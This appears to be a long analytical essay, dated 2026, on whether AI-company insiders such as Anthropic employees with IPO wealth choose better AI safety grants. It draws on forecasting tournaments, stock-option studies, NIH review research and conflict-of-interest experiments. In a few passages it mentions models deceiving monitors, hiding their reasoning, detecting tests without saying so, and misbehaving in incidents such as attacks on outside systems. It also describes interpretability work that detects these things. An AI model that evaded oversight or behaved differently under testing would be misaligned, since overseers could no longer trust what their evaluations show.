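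Current funders have such ties too. Holden Karnofsky, who helped write Anthropic's pilot report in 2025, co-founded Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. Coefficient Giving therefore very likely has some idea what people inside Anthropic are worried about. Confidentiality limits what they can tell it, but a former colleague can convey how worried they are without disclosing anything confidential.

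Employees of AI companies face strict formal limits on sharing what they know. Their employers generally bind them to confidentiality, and Anthropic's employees have also had to consider securities law since its shares began trading publicly. US law forbids people to trade on important information that a company hasn't published, and passing such information to someone who trades on it can also be illegal. News that a major model had failed its safety tests could easily count as important information.

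These rules do little to stop donors from using private knowledge to choose a grant, but they do stop donors from explaining the choice. An Anthropic engineer who has seen monitoring fail can fund a monitoring project, but can't show a grantmaker at Longview the evidence or tell the project exactly which failure to work on. This matters because many new donors are likely to rely on advisers, and the more of the decision they delegate, the less their private information can influence it. An adviser who is told only that a project is important can't tell whether the donor is relying on a test result or a hunch.

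### Do insiders forecast better?

Funders need to predict what AI will be like when the projects they fund finish, so a good test of insiders' knowledge is whether they predict AI progress better than other people. There is little direct evidence on this, and the closest thing to it comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict.

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament that included 80 subject experts and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Its 2025 follow-up, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, scored the predictions that had come due. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts 24.6%. An AI won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had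 given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and experts 8.6%.

The experts were closer on AI, though still badly wrong, and across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate. The AI results would look the same if the experts simply leaned towards expecting fast progress in a period when progress was fast. A handful of questions that all resolved in the same direction isn't enough to distinguish knowledge from a lucky bias. Few of these experts were insiders in the relevant sense, so the tournament is better evidence about technical knowledge than about access to internal models.

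The institute's newer Longitudinal Expert AI Panel does include people from industry. It repeatedly surveys more than 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The first results, published in November 2025, showed no systematic difference between the forecasts of industry professionals and those of academic computer scientists, economists and policy specialists. If working in industry gave people private knowledge that mattered for predictions several years ahead, their forecasts should have differed, so this is modest evidence against a large lead. But "industry" includes many people with no access to a leading company's internal models. The results also don't show whose forecasts were accurate, and they predate the wide gap of late 2026.

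Insiders' reports about their own work are another reason for caution. An Anthropic system card, which describes a model's testing, included a survey of staff who used Claude heavily. The median respondent reported a twofold gain in productivity, while the mean was above three (discussed by wunan and others on LessWrong). A mean so far above the median implies that a few people reported enormous gains, so colleagues with the same tools had very different impressions. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report and found that a staff survey of this kind gave little evidence, because such answers are hard to calibrate.

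*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports an earlier METR experiment in which 16 programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI use allowed or forbidden at random for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools of early 2025 are long out of date, and the slowdown shouldn't be expected to hold now, but the experiment shows that experts can misjudge even work they have just done.

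Company leaders see more than anyone, and they make public predictions with timelines. Some of these predictions have come true. In August 2023 Amodei said that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and chatbots met that description on time. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that 2026 would probably bring systems that could "figure out novel insights". AI's mathematical results in late 2026 clearly confirmed that prediction, which many outsiders would have bet against.

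Other predictions by insiders have been wrong. In April 2024 Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, predicted AI smarter than the smartest human by about the end of 2025. In March 2025 Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By September it wasn't, at least across the software industry. Amodei said that autumn that the prediction had come true inside Anthropic and at some companies it worked with. If so, he was roughly right about what the technology could do for the people who built it, but wrong about how quickly everyone else would use it the same way.

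It is too early to judge one important prediction. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI systems to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. That now looks about right for mathematics. According to Mills, internal models have not yet far surpassed human intellect in virtually every field, but that is a higher bar than the one Anthropic set.

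A handful of remembered predictions from people who also had products to sell and money to raise can't establish a success rate, but they do suggest that AI company leaders have been better at predicting what models will be able to do than what will happen as a result. If so, their forecasts are more useful to a donor choosing a test of models' hacking skills than to one backing a campaign for legislation, who depends much more on predictions of the consequences.

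### Employees and their company's share price

Finance offers a cleaner test of whether ordinary employees know things that outsiders don't, because their decisions can be compared with later share prices. *Information Distribution within Firms* (Huddart and Lang, 2003) studied when tens of thousands of employees at a small group of US companies exercised their stock options. Employees who expect the price to rise have a reason to wait, so if they are well informed, a burst of exercises should be followed by weak returns, and on average it was. Junior employees' decisions predicted returns about as well as senior employees' did, which suggests that useful information spreads well beyond the executives.

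Babenko and Sen (2016), in *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?*, studied the plans through which companies sell shares to their staff, usually at a discount. Companies whose employees bought heavily outperformed companies whose employees bought little by roughly 10% over the next year. That is a large difference for the stock market, where professional investors compete for far smaller advantages.

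By contrast, *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (Benartzi, 2001) found that when employees put more of their retirement savings into their employer's stock, this didn't predict better returns afterwards. Employees were betting that past success would continue. They put about 10% of their discretionary contributions into company stock at the companies whose shares had performed worst over the previous ten years, and about 40% at the best performers.

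The results are compatible if employees know something about the coming months but little about the longer run. An engineer can tell that a product is going well before the sales figures appear, but that is weak evidence about the company's position in five years. Each employee sees only a small part of the business, which may explain why the information shows up in the combined decisions of thousands of them. A grant chosen by one insider doesn't benefit from averaging across many people.

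The comparison also makes insider donors look better informed than they are, because the employees in these studies were predicting the fortunes of their own company, the subject they knew best. The equivalent for an Anthropic engineer is predicting what the next Claude model will be able to do. To fund an outside research group well, the engineer has to predict whether it will produce useful work over the next three years. That is a different subject with a longer horizon, and the engineer will often know less about it than a grantmaker who has funded the group before.

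## Does technical knowledge lead to better grants?

How much an engineer's knowledge of AI models improves a grant depends on what the money is for.

### What decides a grant

Inside knowledge should help most with technical alignment research, the work of trying to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. For example, a university lab might request $2 million to build a tool that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. An Anthropic engineer might know that the newest internal models do much of their reasoning without writing it down, so the tool would miss most of the important reasoning. The engineer might also know that a colleague built something similar last year. An outsider can easily fund a project without knowing that it has already failed or succeeded inside a company.

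In both cases the engineer's knowledge gives a reason to reject the grant. It helps less in choosing which project to fund, because that also depends on whether the lab's researchers are good and whether anyone will use what they build. Avoiding wasted grants is still very valuable, but a current funder could get some of the same benefit by asking a few engineers to spend an afternoon reviewing its shortlist, even if confidentiality meant they could only say "I wouldn't fund this one".

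Evaluations, which test models' capabilities and behavior, depend on much the same knowledge. But an evaluation is useful only if people who distrust the company believe the result. METR told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions", and that it has generally been stricter in practice. So some of the people who know best which tests METR should build can't fund them, though they can offer advice or fund evaluators with looser rules.

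Technical knowledge can help a donor decide whether to fund a policy group. If the group proposes a law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, an engineer can say how easily a developer could stay under the limit. But most of the decision depends on other things, such as whether legislators will listen to the group and whether its bill would survive in court.

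The argument over Anthropic's own draft AI bill, which leaked in 2026, is an example. Mowshowitz judged it stronger than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. Anthropic's technical knowledge is not in doubt. The objection concerns how much state law is worth giving up for a national one, and knowing how models work doesn't settle that. (A critic could also blame Anthropic's interests rather than any gap in its knowledge, and from outside the two are hard to tell apart.)

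Inside knowledge helps donors judge whether a public campaign is worth running at all, but it helps them much less in choosing which campaign to fund. PauseAI, for example, campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Whether a halt would be wise depends partly on how dangerous the next models are, and someone who has watched an internal model deceive its monitors has better grounds than most people for an opinion on that. But an engineer is probably no better than anyone else at guessing whether a grant to PauseAI would bring a halt closer, because that depends on how voters and politicians react to protests.

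Technical knowledge of AI gives donors almost no advantage in choosing grants for causes unrelated to AI. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, recommends groups that provide malaria medicines and bed nets. The case for those grants rests on evidence about costs and deaths averted, which anyone can read. Inside knowledge might affect the timing of grants. A donor who expects AI to transform medicine within ten years could prefer funding bed nets now to funding a laboratory that opens in 2035.

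Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, thinks insiders should give in the field they know. He told Transformer he would be "very enthusiastic" about Anthropic employees using their money "to make their own industry better", since they deal with it every day and know it better than anyone. This is good advice if the choice is between AI and malaria, and it supports insiders who fund technical research and tests. But in the same article, Wenar says that AI companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure without accountability mechanisms for the whole industry. Those would have to come largely from law and politics, which are outside the expertise he credits insiders with.

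### Anthropic's change of course on interpretability

A recent decision at Anthropic helps to show how useful advance knowledge would be to a donor, even in technical research. For years, the company's interpretability team mainly aimed to explain AI models completely, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these produce the models' behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that over the past year the team had moved towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

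Much of the reason is urgency. Developers often check on a model by reading its written reasoning, which works less well as models get better at solving problems without writing anything down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly could make up for some of the loss. Anthropic also needs them to find out why its models misbehaved in real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems. Another reason Lindsey gives is that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better.

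Suppose a donor knew at the start of 2026 that this was coming, and was about to give an outside group $3 million over three years to work towards a complete explanation of a small model. The donor would naturally have moved the money closer to the team's new priorities. It could have paid for independent checks on whether the text translations are accurate, or for a group that investigates incidents without relying on the company's account. A more cautious donor might have kept the original grant but paid for one year at a time.

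The opposite response would have been just as reasonable. Anthropic needs the short-term work for its own models and will pay for it anyway, whereas the long-term research has lost much of the support of one of its main backers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the news lowers the donor's estimate of the chance that the long-term research succeeds from 10% to 5%, but raises the share of the work that wouldn't happen without the donor from 30% to 90%. The expected value of the grant is proportional to the product of the two, which rises from 3% to 4.5%, so the donor should be keener on the original grant after hearing that Anthropic is moving away from long-term research.

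So the donor needed to know what Anthropic was about to do, and also how far the team was responding to urgency and how far it had lost faith in the old approach. A member of the team could have had a good sense of this by the spring, but an Anthropic employee in sales or security probably couldn't.

An outsider who read widely could have had a fair idea too, because Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar shift a year earlier and explained it publicly. Smith and seven colleagues announced a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems on which the team could measure its progress in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post dated 1 December 2025. Nanda described the experience behind the decision in a talk the next day, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

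The DeepMind team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, a technique that splits a model's internal activity into many components in the hope that each will match a recognisable concept. The autoencoders helped researchers come up with unexpected explanations for what a model was doing, but much simpler methods did better when researchers already knew which concept they were looking for.

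One of Nanda's examples came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misalignment in Anthropic's tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at detecting that it was being tested. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on one about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from detecting the tests, so they could measure its behavior again. Nanda thought the long effort to explain models completely had been useless for this purpose, and that the method that worked was close to the simplest one anyone could have tried.

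According to the talk, when members of the team explore an idea out of curiosity, they aim to stop after two weeks and look for an objective task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful. If they can't find one, they change their approach or move on. A funder with no inside knowledge can ask an applicant what that task would be.

The alternative Lindsey describes as promising was public by May 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model writes a description of the activity, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt version is close to the original. Anthropic used the method to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release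 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic also published the code and trained versions for popular open models, so outside groups could build on the method seven months before the team explained its new priorities.

A careful outsider could therefore have predicted most of this. Anthropic's staff also knew that their own team was making the same shift and how far it would go. That knowledge was somewhat useful, but most employees can't give away their shares until the spring of 2027, and by then Lindsey's reasons will have been public for about five months.

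### Expert reviewers of medical research

Nobody has measured whether people from AI companies choose better safety grants than other people. The closest good evidence comes from medicine, where economists have studied how scientists judge work similar to their own.

In a study of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Li found that reviewers are both better informed and more biased about work in their own area. To separate knowledge from bias, a researcher needs to know how good the rejected applications were. Scientists who apply for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the work, and tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li therefore matched each of the almost 100,000 applications in the 2013 draft to related articles that the applicant published too soon afterwards for the grant to have affected them, and used these to estimate the application's quality.

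Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get more citations, so a simple comparison would confuse closeness with quality. NIH committees have permanent members, who serve for four years, and temporary members, who are similarly qualified but have less influence. So Li compared applicants reviewed at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of committee members, but by different numbers of permanent ones.

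Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as a quarter-standard-deviation improvement in the application's quality. But committees were better at telling strong applications from weak ones when a permanent member was close to the applicant. In the draft, the relevant correlation is more than 50% higher in those cases. Still, if committees had treated these applicants like everyone else, the quality of the research they funded would have fallen by only 2% to 3% on net.

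For a donor giving away $100 million, a gain of that size would be roughly like having another $2 million or $3 million to give. The other scientists on these committees were also knowledgeable, so the comparison is reasonably similar to one between an Anthropic researcher and a technically trained grantmaker at Coefficient. It suggests that the researcher's advantage might be modest, even before considering equity. The advantage could be larger in AI if AI companies keep more of their results secret than medical labs do.

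*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes a later experiment that found bias in the opposite direction. The team worked with a US medical school to redesign the first round of a grant competition for research on hormone-related disease. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers to review the 150 short proposals submitted, and randomly assigned 15 to each. Only some of the reviewers had published on such diseases. All of them scored their proposals from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written them or who else was reviewing them.

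Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a gap of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between strict and generous reviewers. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more of a proposal's flaws, while its merits are easier for everyone to see. They had no measure of true quality, so the experts may have been right. Using only the closest reviewers' scores moved the average proposal by about 32 places in the ranking of 150.

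Very novel proposals also received lower scores, and reviewers who knew the subject well marked them down about as much as other reviewers did. If AI safety donors behave the same way, insiders will underrate unfamiliar ideas too, and averaging the opinions of many donors won't correct the bias.

The experiment also found that reviewers far from a subject did not give more scattered scores than reviewers close to it. This gives little support to the idea that insiders will be much more consistent judges overall. There were some signs, though, that the closest reviewers were better at separating the best proposals from the good ones, which is a useful advantage.

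The two studies may disagree because their reviewers knew different things about the applicants. NIH reviewers knew whose application they were reading and discussed it as a group, and Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited them. At the medical school, reviewers saw only the content of the applications and worked alone. Boudreau and colleagues mention these differences among several possible explanations. If these differences do explain the disagreement, people may judge ideas harshly when they understand them well but still favor applicants they know. Donors from AI companies will usually know who is asking for money, and the applicant will sometimes be a former colleague, so they will probably behave more like the NIH reviewers.

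In AI, too, closeness probably brings both better knowledge and bias, but there is much less reason to expect the same balance between them. The NIH reviewers could gain attention and money for their own field, but they didn't hold shares in a company whose growth the research might restrain. Boudreau and colleagues found no sign that private interests affected the scores, but the reviewers they studied had very little at stake. Knowledge only narrowly outweighed bias at the NIH, so a moderately stronger private interest could have reversed the result.

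Bias can also do damage before anyone applies for a grant. Love, in *When the Experts Are Biased*, quotes Li's point that a researcher who expects the NIH to be biased against her field may put less effort into her research and her application. Similarly, if people expect the new AI safety money to go mainly to technical research, fewer of them may start policy groups. A donor who later looks for a good policy group would then find few, and may wrongly conclude that there was never much worth funding.

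### Insiders who have already made grants

A few people at AI companies have already made safety grants with other people's money. Manifund gives budgets to regrantors, who choose grants on their own judgement. Its regrantors have included Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. Hubinger also helped choose grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individuals and new projects, though he started while working at a research nonprofit, before he joined Anthropic.

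Manifund makes its grants public, so someone could compare the insiders' choices with those of other regrantors and see which projects worked out. No one seems to have published such an assessment for Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund, so the claim that insiders make better grants appears untested.

A comparison would also need many grants. Even if insiders had a big advantage, with 40% of their grants succeeding compared with 30% of other regrantors' grants, a study would need about 350 grants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Manifund made 234 AI safety grants in total in 2025. Researchers might learn more by looking closely at cases where an insider funded something that other funders had turned down, because those are the decisions that inside knowledge could have changed.

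Those 234 grants totaled about $6 million, or roughly $26,000 each, and the Long-Term Future Fund's grants generally range from $5,000 to $200,000. Someone who is good at choosing promising researchers at that scale might still choose badly between two institutions that each want $20 million. Hubinger and Nanda also work on AI safety full time and know many of the people who do so outside the companies. Most of the employees who are about to become donors work on other things, so even an excellent record from these two would be weak evidence of how well the rest will do.

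## Do equity and loyalty distort a donor's judgement?

The medical reviewers in Li's study favoured their own field even though they had no equity at stake. An insider donor from Anthropic may have most of their wealth in the company and also spend every working day there.

Bias could enter such a donor's judgement in three ways. First, a donor with a stake in an AI company has a financial reason to reject some conclusions, such as that AI companies should grow more slowly. Second, loyalty to colleagues and to a shared mission makes the same conclusions unpleasant, even for someone with no shares. Third, people who think a company's work is wrong rarely apply to join it, so its staff would lean in its favour even if nobody had changed their mind since arriving. Selling shares does nothing about the second and third biases.

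### What a grant can cost a shareholder

Suppose an engineer with $20 million in Anthropic shares is considering a $1 million grant to a campaign for strict limits on new AI models. If the campaign succeeds, the share price will fall by a tenth and the engineer will lose $2 million. That sounds like a strong reason to refuse, but the campaign might succeed or fail whatever the engineer does. The expected cost of the grant to the engineer's own portfolio is

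value of shares × fall in price × change in the chance of success

If the grant raises the campaign's chance of success by one percentage point, the expected loss is $20 million × 0.1 × 0.01, or $20,000. This is 2% of the grant, which the engineer has already decided to give away. One percentage point is a high estimate for the effect of a single gift on a national campaign, and at a tenth of a point the expected loss is $2,000.

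The calculation is different for a founder. The value of the founders' pledges implies that each of the seven holds about $20 billion of stock at the offer price and will keep about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

| Shares held | Loss if the campaign succeeds | Expected loss if the grant adds 1 point | Expected loss if it adds 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | $200,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
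| $20 million | $2 million | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| $4 billion (what a founder keeps) | $400 million | $4 million | $400,000 |
| $20 billion (a founder's whole stake) | $2 billion | $20 million | $2 million |

Simple self-interest could therefore influence a founder, but it explains very little about the thousands of employees with much smaller holdings.

Donors who have promised to give their shares away still have an interest in the share price. If it falls, they have less to give, and the company's matching gift shrinks too. Many of these people care about charity for its own sake. Pollard reports that Dario Amodei and his co-founder Jared Kaplan spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes would do the most good. Someone like that could sincerely object to a campaign that would lower the share price, because it would leave less money for malaria nets.

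Even so, the expected loss to charity from one grant is also small. If equity distorts most insiders' judgement, it must do so through motivated belief, the tendency to find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion one wants to reach. An engineer who decides that their employer is doing serious harm faces much more than a $20,000 loss. They may feel obliged to resign, give up shares they haven't yet earned, and accept that they have spent years making the world more dangerous.

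Donors lose almost nothing by deciding that their employer is doing good, even if that comfortable belief is false. One grant barely changes the outcome, so self-interest gives a donor little reason to refuse to fund a campaign. For the same reason, a donor who wrongly refuses will never notice the difference.

### Experiments that gave people shares

People who own shares differ from people who don't in many other ways, so surveys can't easily show whether ownership changes anyone's views. The economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem by handing out shares at random. *If you want Israelis to favor peace negotiations, let them trade stocks* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) describes the design of their study, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2019. About six weeks before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo randomly divided 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters into groups. Two groups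 of about 400 people received either Israeli or Palestinian shares, another 200 or so people got vouchers for an index fund, and the rest received nothing to invest. The researchers encouraged the investors to trade once a week for seven weeks.

By the end, the investors were about five percentage points less likely than the others to vote for Likud, the more hawkish governing party, and four to six points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart peace talks. For comparison, an earlier study found that living within range of Palestinian rockets raised the right-wing vote by two to six points. The change was still visible a year later, according to *A New Kind of Peace Studies* (Andrews, 2018).

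The investors had at most $100 each in the market, far too little to profit from voting for peace. The effect was just as strong among people who had sold everything before the election. Jha told Andrews that the investors had been learning by watching prices rise when negotiations looked likely and fall when the peace process was in trouble.

If that is right, share ownership may have improved their judgement. Conflict harms the economy, and people with no investments may have underrated that harm. But owners learn about only some consequences from a share price. An engineer who follows Anthropic's share price will quickly learn how a new regulation affects the shares, but will learn much less about a small chance of a disaster that would mostly hurt people who own none.

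A later experiment measured attitudes more relevant to this question. Yotam Margalit and Shayo recruited 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never owned shares, and randomly chose 1,560 of them to manage investments for six weeks. According to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*, people who invested £50 of real money in real companies moved to the right on economic fairness, inequality and the role of luck in success, by 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. They also moved to the right on market regulation and taxation.

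There was no detectable effect on participants who traded real shares with imaginary money. Others invested real money in assets linked to American sports teams, and the effect on them was smaller and not statistically significant. There was little sign that people whose investments did well changed their views more. Growing trust in markets would explain that better than a simple wish to protect profits.

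The Israeli investors moved left on peace and the English ones moved right on economics, so owning shares doesn't push everyone towards the same side of politics. In both countries they moved towards the policies that investors tend to favour. This is good evidence that a financial stake can change political views through something other than greed. It is weaker evidence of how large the change would be for an Anthropic engineer, who has far more at stake but has probably thought about AI policy for years. In Israel, the biggest shifts were among people who had never traded before.

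### Working for one side

An employee also represents the company. Engineers at Anthropic help recruit colleagues, answer worried relatives and sometimes defend the company's decisions online. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people who have spoken for one side can set that role aside when asked for their honest opinion.

The first experiment used 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms. Each read five cases in which a company proposed a debatable way of doing its accounts. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the second. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but the difference was not statistically significant.

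An eight-point gap is not huge, but it appeared even though nobody was actually paying these auditors to please a client and they had reasons to be careful. All of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which closed after a criminal conviction connected with its auditing, and the consent form they signed had "bias" in its title.

The second experiment separated the effect of loyalty from that of money. Moore and colleagues put 112 volunteers into groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. The buyer and seller negotiated over an invented company. Each adviser also gave the researchers a valuation that neither side would see. The researchers asked the advisers to be as impartial as possible and offered a bonus for coming close to the $14 million figure set by a panel of professors. Sellers' advisers gave an average of $17.6 million, and buyers' advisers $9.8 million.

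Some advisers earned more if their side got a better price, some hoped for further business, and some got a flat fee of $9. The form of payment made no significant difference to the private valuations, and even the advisers on a flat fee were biased. In a third experiment, every adviser got the flat fee, and the gap between the two sides was again large, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Advisers who had spent a few minutes getting to know their clients were not significantly more biased than the rest.

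Advisers had little sense of how biased they were. In the second experiment, buyers' advisers admitted that their role had probably affected them, but guessed that it had lowered their valuations by only about $130,000. Their valuations were actually $4.2 million below the experts'. Advisers could also bet on their own accuracy, and the accurate ones were no more likely to do so than the others.

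These results don't rule out an effect of pay. The second experiment had only 56 advisers, spread over three forms of payment and competing for a few dollars, so the researchers could easily have missed one. The results show that taking a side can be enough to bias a private judgement, even for someone who is trying to be fair and has a reason to be accurate. An insider donor's promise to judge each grant on its merits is therefore weak protection against bias.

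Outside the laboratory, people who have a financial stake in a company are usually loyal to it too, which makes the two motives hard to separate. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Fortune (2026), and the board gave in. Either motive could explain the threat. Many employees expected to sell shares soon in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the deal in doubt. They also liked their colleagues, believed in what they were building and could see everyone around them signing the letter that threatened to leave.

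Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, has described how loyalty can affect reasoning inside an AI company. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that there is sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors.

### Who joins, and who stays

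The founders of Anthropic left OpenAI because they thought its leaders didn't take safety seriously enough, and most of the early employees came from the AI safety community, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They thought AI was dangerous and that a careful company should build it. Many other people agreed that AI was dangerous but thought that even a careful company shouldn't build it, and few of them would have applied.

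Selection of this kind can produce a biased group from unbiased people. Suppose that working at a company does as much good as harm, so its true value is zero. People who consider joining can't observe this, and their estimates scatter evenly around zero with a standard deviation of 4 points, like the outsiders' estimates in the earlier example. If everyone with a positive estimate joins and nobody else does, the staff will overrate the work by 3.2 points on average. Their estimates will also vary less than the original group's, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points.

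The insider in the earlier example had a bias of 3 and noise of 2, and the noise was lower supposedly because they understood the technology better. But selection alone could produce nearly the same pattern in people who had learned nothing since they joined.

People also join AI companies for the pay, the colleagues or the research. A company with more than 5,000 employees must have hired many who never thought much about whether it should exist, so later hires are probably less selected for their beliefs.

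Selection has also made Anthropic's staff more worried about AI than most people. After Coxon wrote that AI companies were "gambling with our lives", Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people there believe AI could kill everyone. Hubinger put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Hubinger is the person responsible for that alignment work.

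Hubinger's reply is good evidence that holding a stake in a company and working there don't stop insiders from admitting bad news. But Anthropic's own listing document already warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The conclusion that would cost a shareholder most is that Anthropic itself should stop, or that the law should force it to slow down a great deal. Hubinger also wrote that the company was trying its best.

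Amodei has publicly favoured a middle course on the speed of AI development. In an interview on the day of Anthropic's listing, he compared AI progress to a car that can suddenly go at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and suggested driving at 90 while working out how to do so safely (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). An insider and an outsider could agree about the danger and still disagree about how fast to go, and bias is more likely to affect their judgement of the speed than of the danger.

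Selection continues after people join, because those who change their minds tend to leave, and it also affects who has money to give. Coxon told Mills that Anthropic's shares begin to vest, or become the employee's own, after six months. He left after four, so he has no Anthropic shares to donate. An employee who takes five years to decide that the company is reckless will leave rich. Employees who take longer to decide this will usually have more money to give, and those who never do will usually have the most.

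### Insiders who turned against their companies

Several people have become rich from a technology company and then opposed it. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, left in 2007 and later sold his shares. In 2019 he called for the government to break up the company, and he helped launch a $10 million fund to campaign against monopolies. Brian Acton, a co-founder of the messaging service WhatsApp, sold it to Facebook in 2014 and left in 2017, giving up about $850 million in shares that hadn't vested. In 2018 he told people to delete Facebook and put $50 million into the foundation behind Signal, a rival service.

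Daniel Kokotajlo took a more personal risk. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked him to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, which put at risk shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported the policy, so he kept the shares, but he couldn't have known he would when he refused. Coxon gave up Anthropic shares by leaving early, and he criticises both companies although he still owns OpenAI stock.

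Acton is the nearest precedent for an insider donor who funds something his old company would rather not deal with. But he, Hughes, Kokotajlo and Coxon had all left by the time they became public opponents. They are also famous partly because what they did was unusual. Facebook made thousands of employees rich, and nobody seems to have counted how many gave money to its critics, so these examples show that insiders can turn against their former company but not how often they do.

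The cases of Kokotajlo and Coxon don't establish that leaving a company frees people's judgement. Both reached their conclusions while they were still employees with shares to lose, and then resigned because of those conclusions. This counts against the idea that equity and loyalty make such conclusions impossible. It also implies that the donors who still work at Anthropic in 2027 will mostly be people who haven't reached them.

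Criticism from a rival company's former staff is weaker evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company "most likely" to "get everyone killed". Adler may well be right about their views, but he wasn't risking a career at Anthropic by saying so.

### Selling, diversifying or resigning

A donor who worries about their own bias could sell the shares. For the engineer with $20 million, selling nine tenths of them would cut the expected cost of the campaign grant from $20,000 to $2,000, but $20,000 was already a weak motive. Selling would help more if it also made the donor more willing to believe unwelcome things about the company. The Israeli experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would, because people who had sold everything held the same new views as people who hadn't. An employee who sold would also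 still have a salary, unvested shares and a manager at the company.

For a founder, diversifying would matter much more, because the direct financial interest is large. It would also be slower and more conspicuous.

Donors can remove part of their financial interest in a company before they spend the money. A donor-advised fund can sell donated shares and buy a mix of other investments, so the amount available for grants no longer depends on one company. US donors also avoid the capital gains tax they would pay if they sold the shares first.

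Some donors have a serious reason to keep AI shares. Jaan Tallinn, whose money the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes, has argued that his giving is most needed if AI progresses quickly, which is also when his AI investments will be worth most. The argument is sound but incomplete. Keeping the shares also gives a donor a lasting interest in the success of the companies whose risks the grants are supposed to reduce, and donors who would like to keep their shares anyway have a motive to accept the argument.

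Resigning deals with loyalty more directly, because a former employee no longer has to represent the company, but old friendships and the effect of selection remain. The donor also stops receiving new inside information, and what they already know soon goes out of date, so they will find it hard to stay both well informed and independent of the company for long.

Declaring an interest is easier than any of these steps, but it may not help. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* describes a 2005 experiment by Cain and colleagues in which people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser. The estimators earned more for accuracy, while advisers with a conflict of interest earned more when the estimate was high. Those advisers exaggerated the value, and disclosing the conflict could make the problem worse. Advisers who have disclosed a conflict may feel free to exaggerate further,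 and listeners often don't discount the advice enough.

The experiment applies most clearly to an insider who advises other donors. When an Anthropic researcher tells an independent funder "I own shares, but I think this campaign is a bad idea", the funder still has to decide how much to discount that opinion. When the researcher is giving away their own money, declaring the shares is useful to journalists and the recipient organisation, but nobody else is there to correct the decision.

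### Current funders' ties to the same companies

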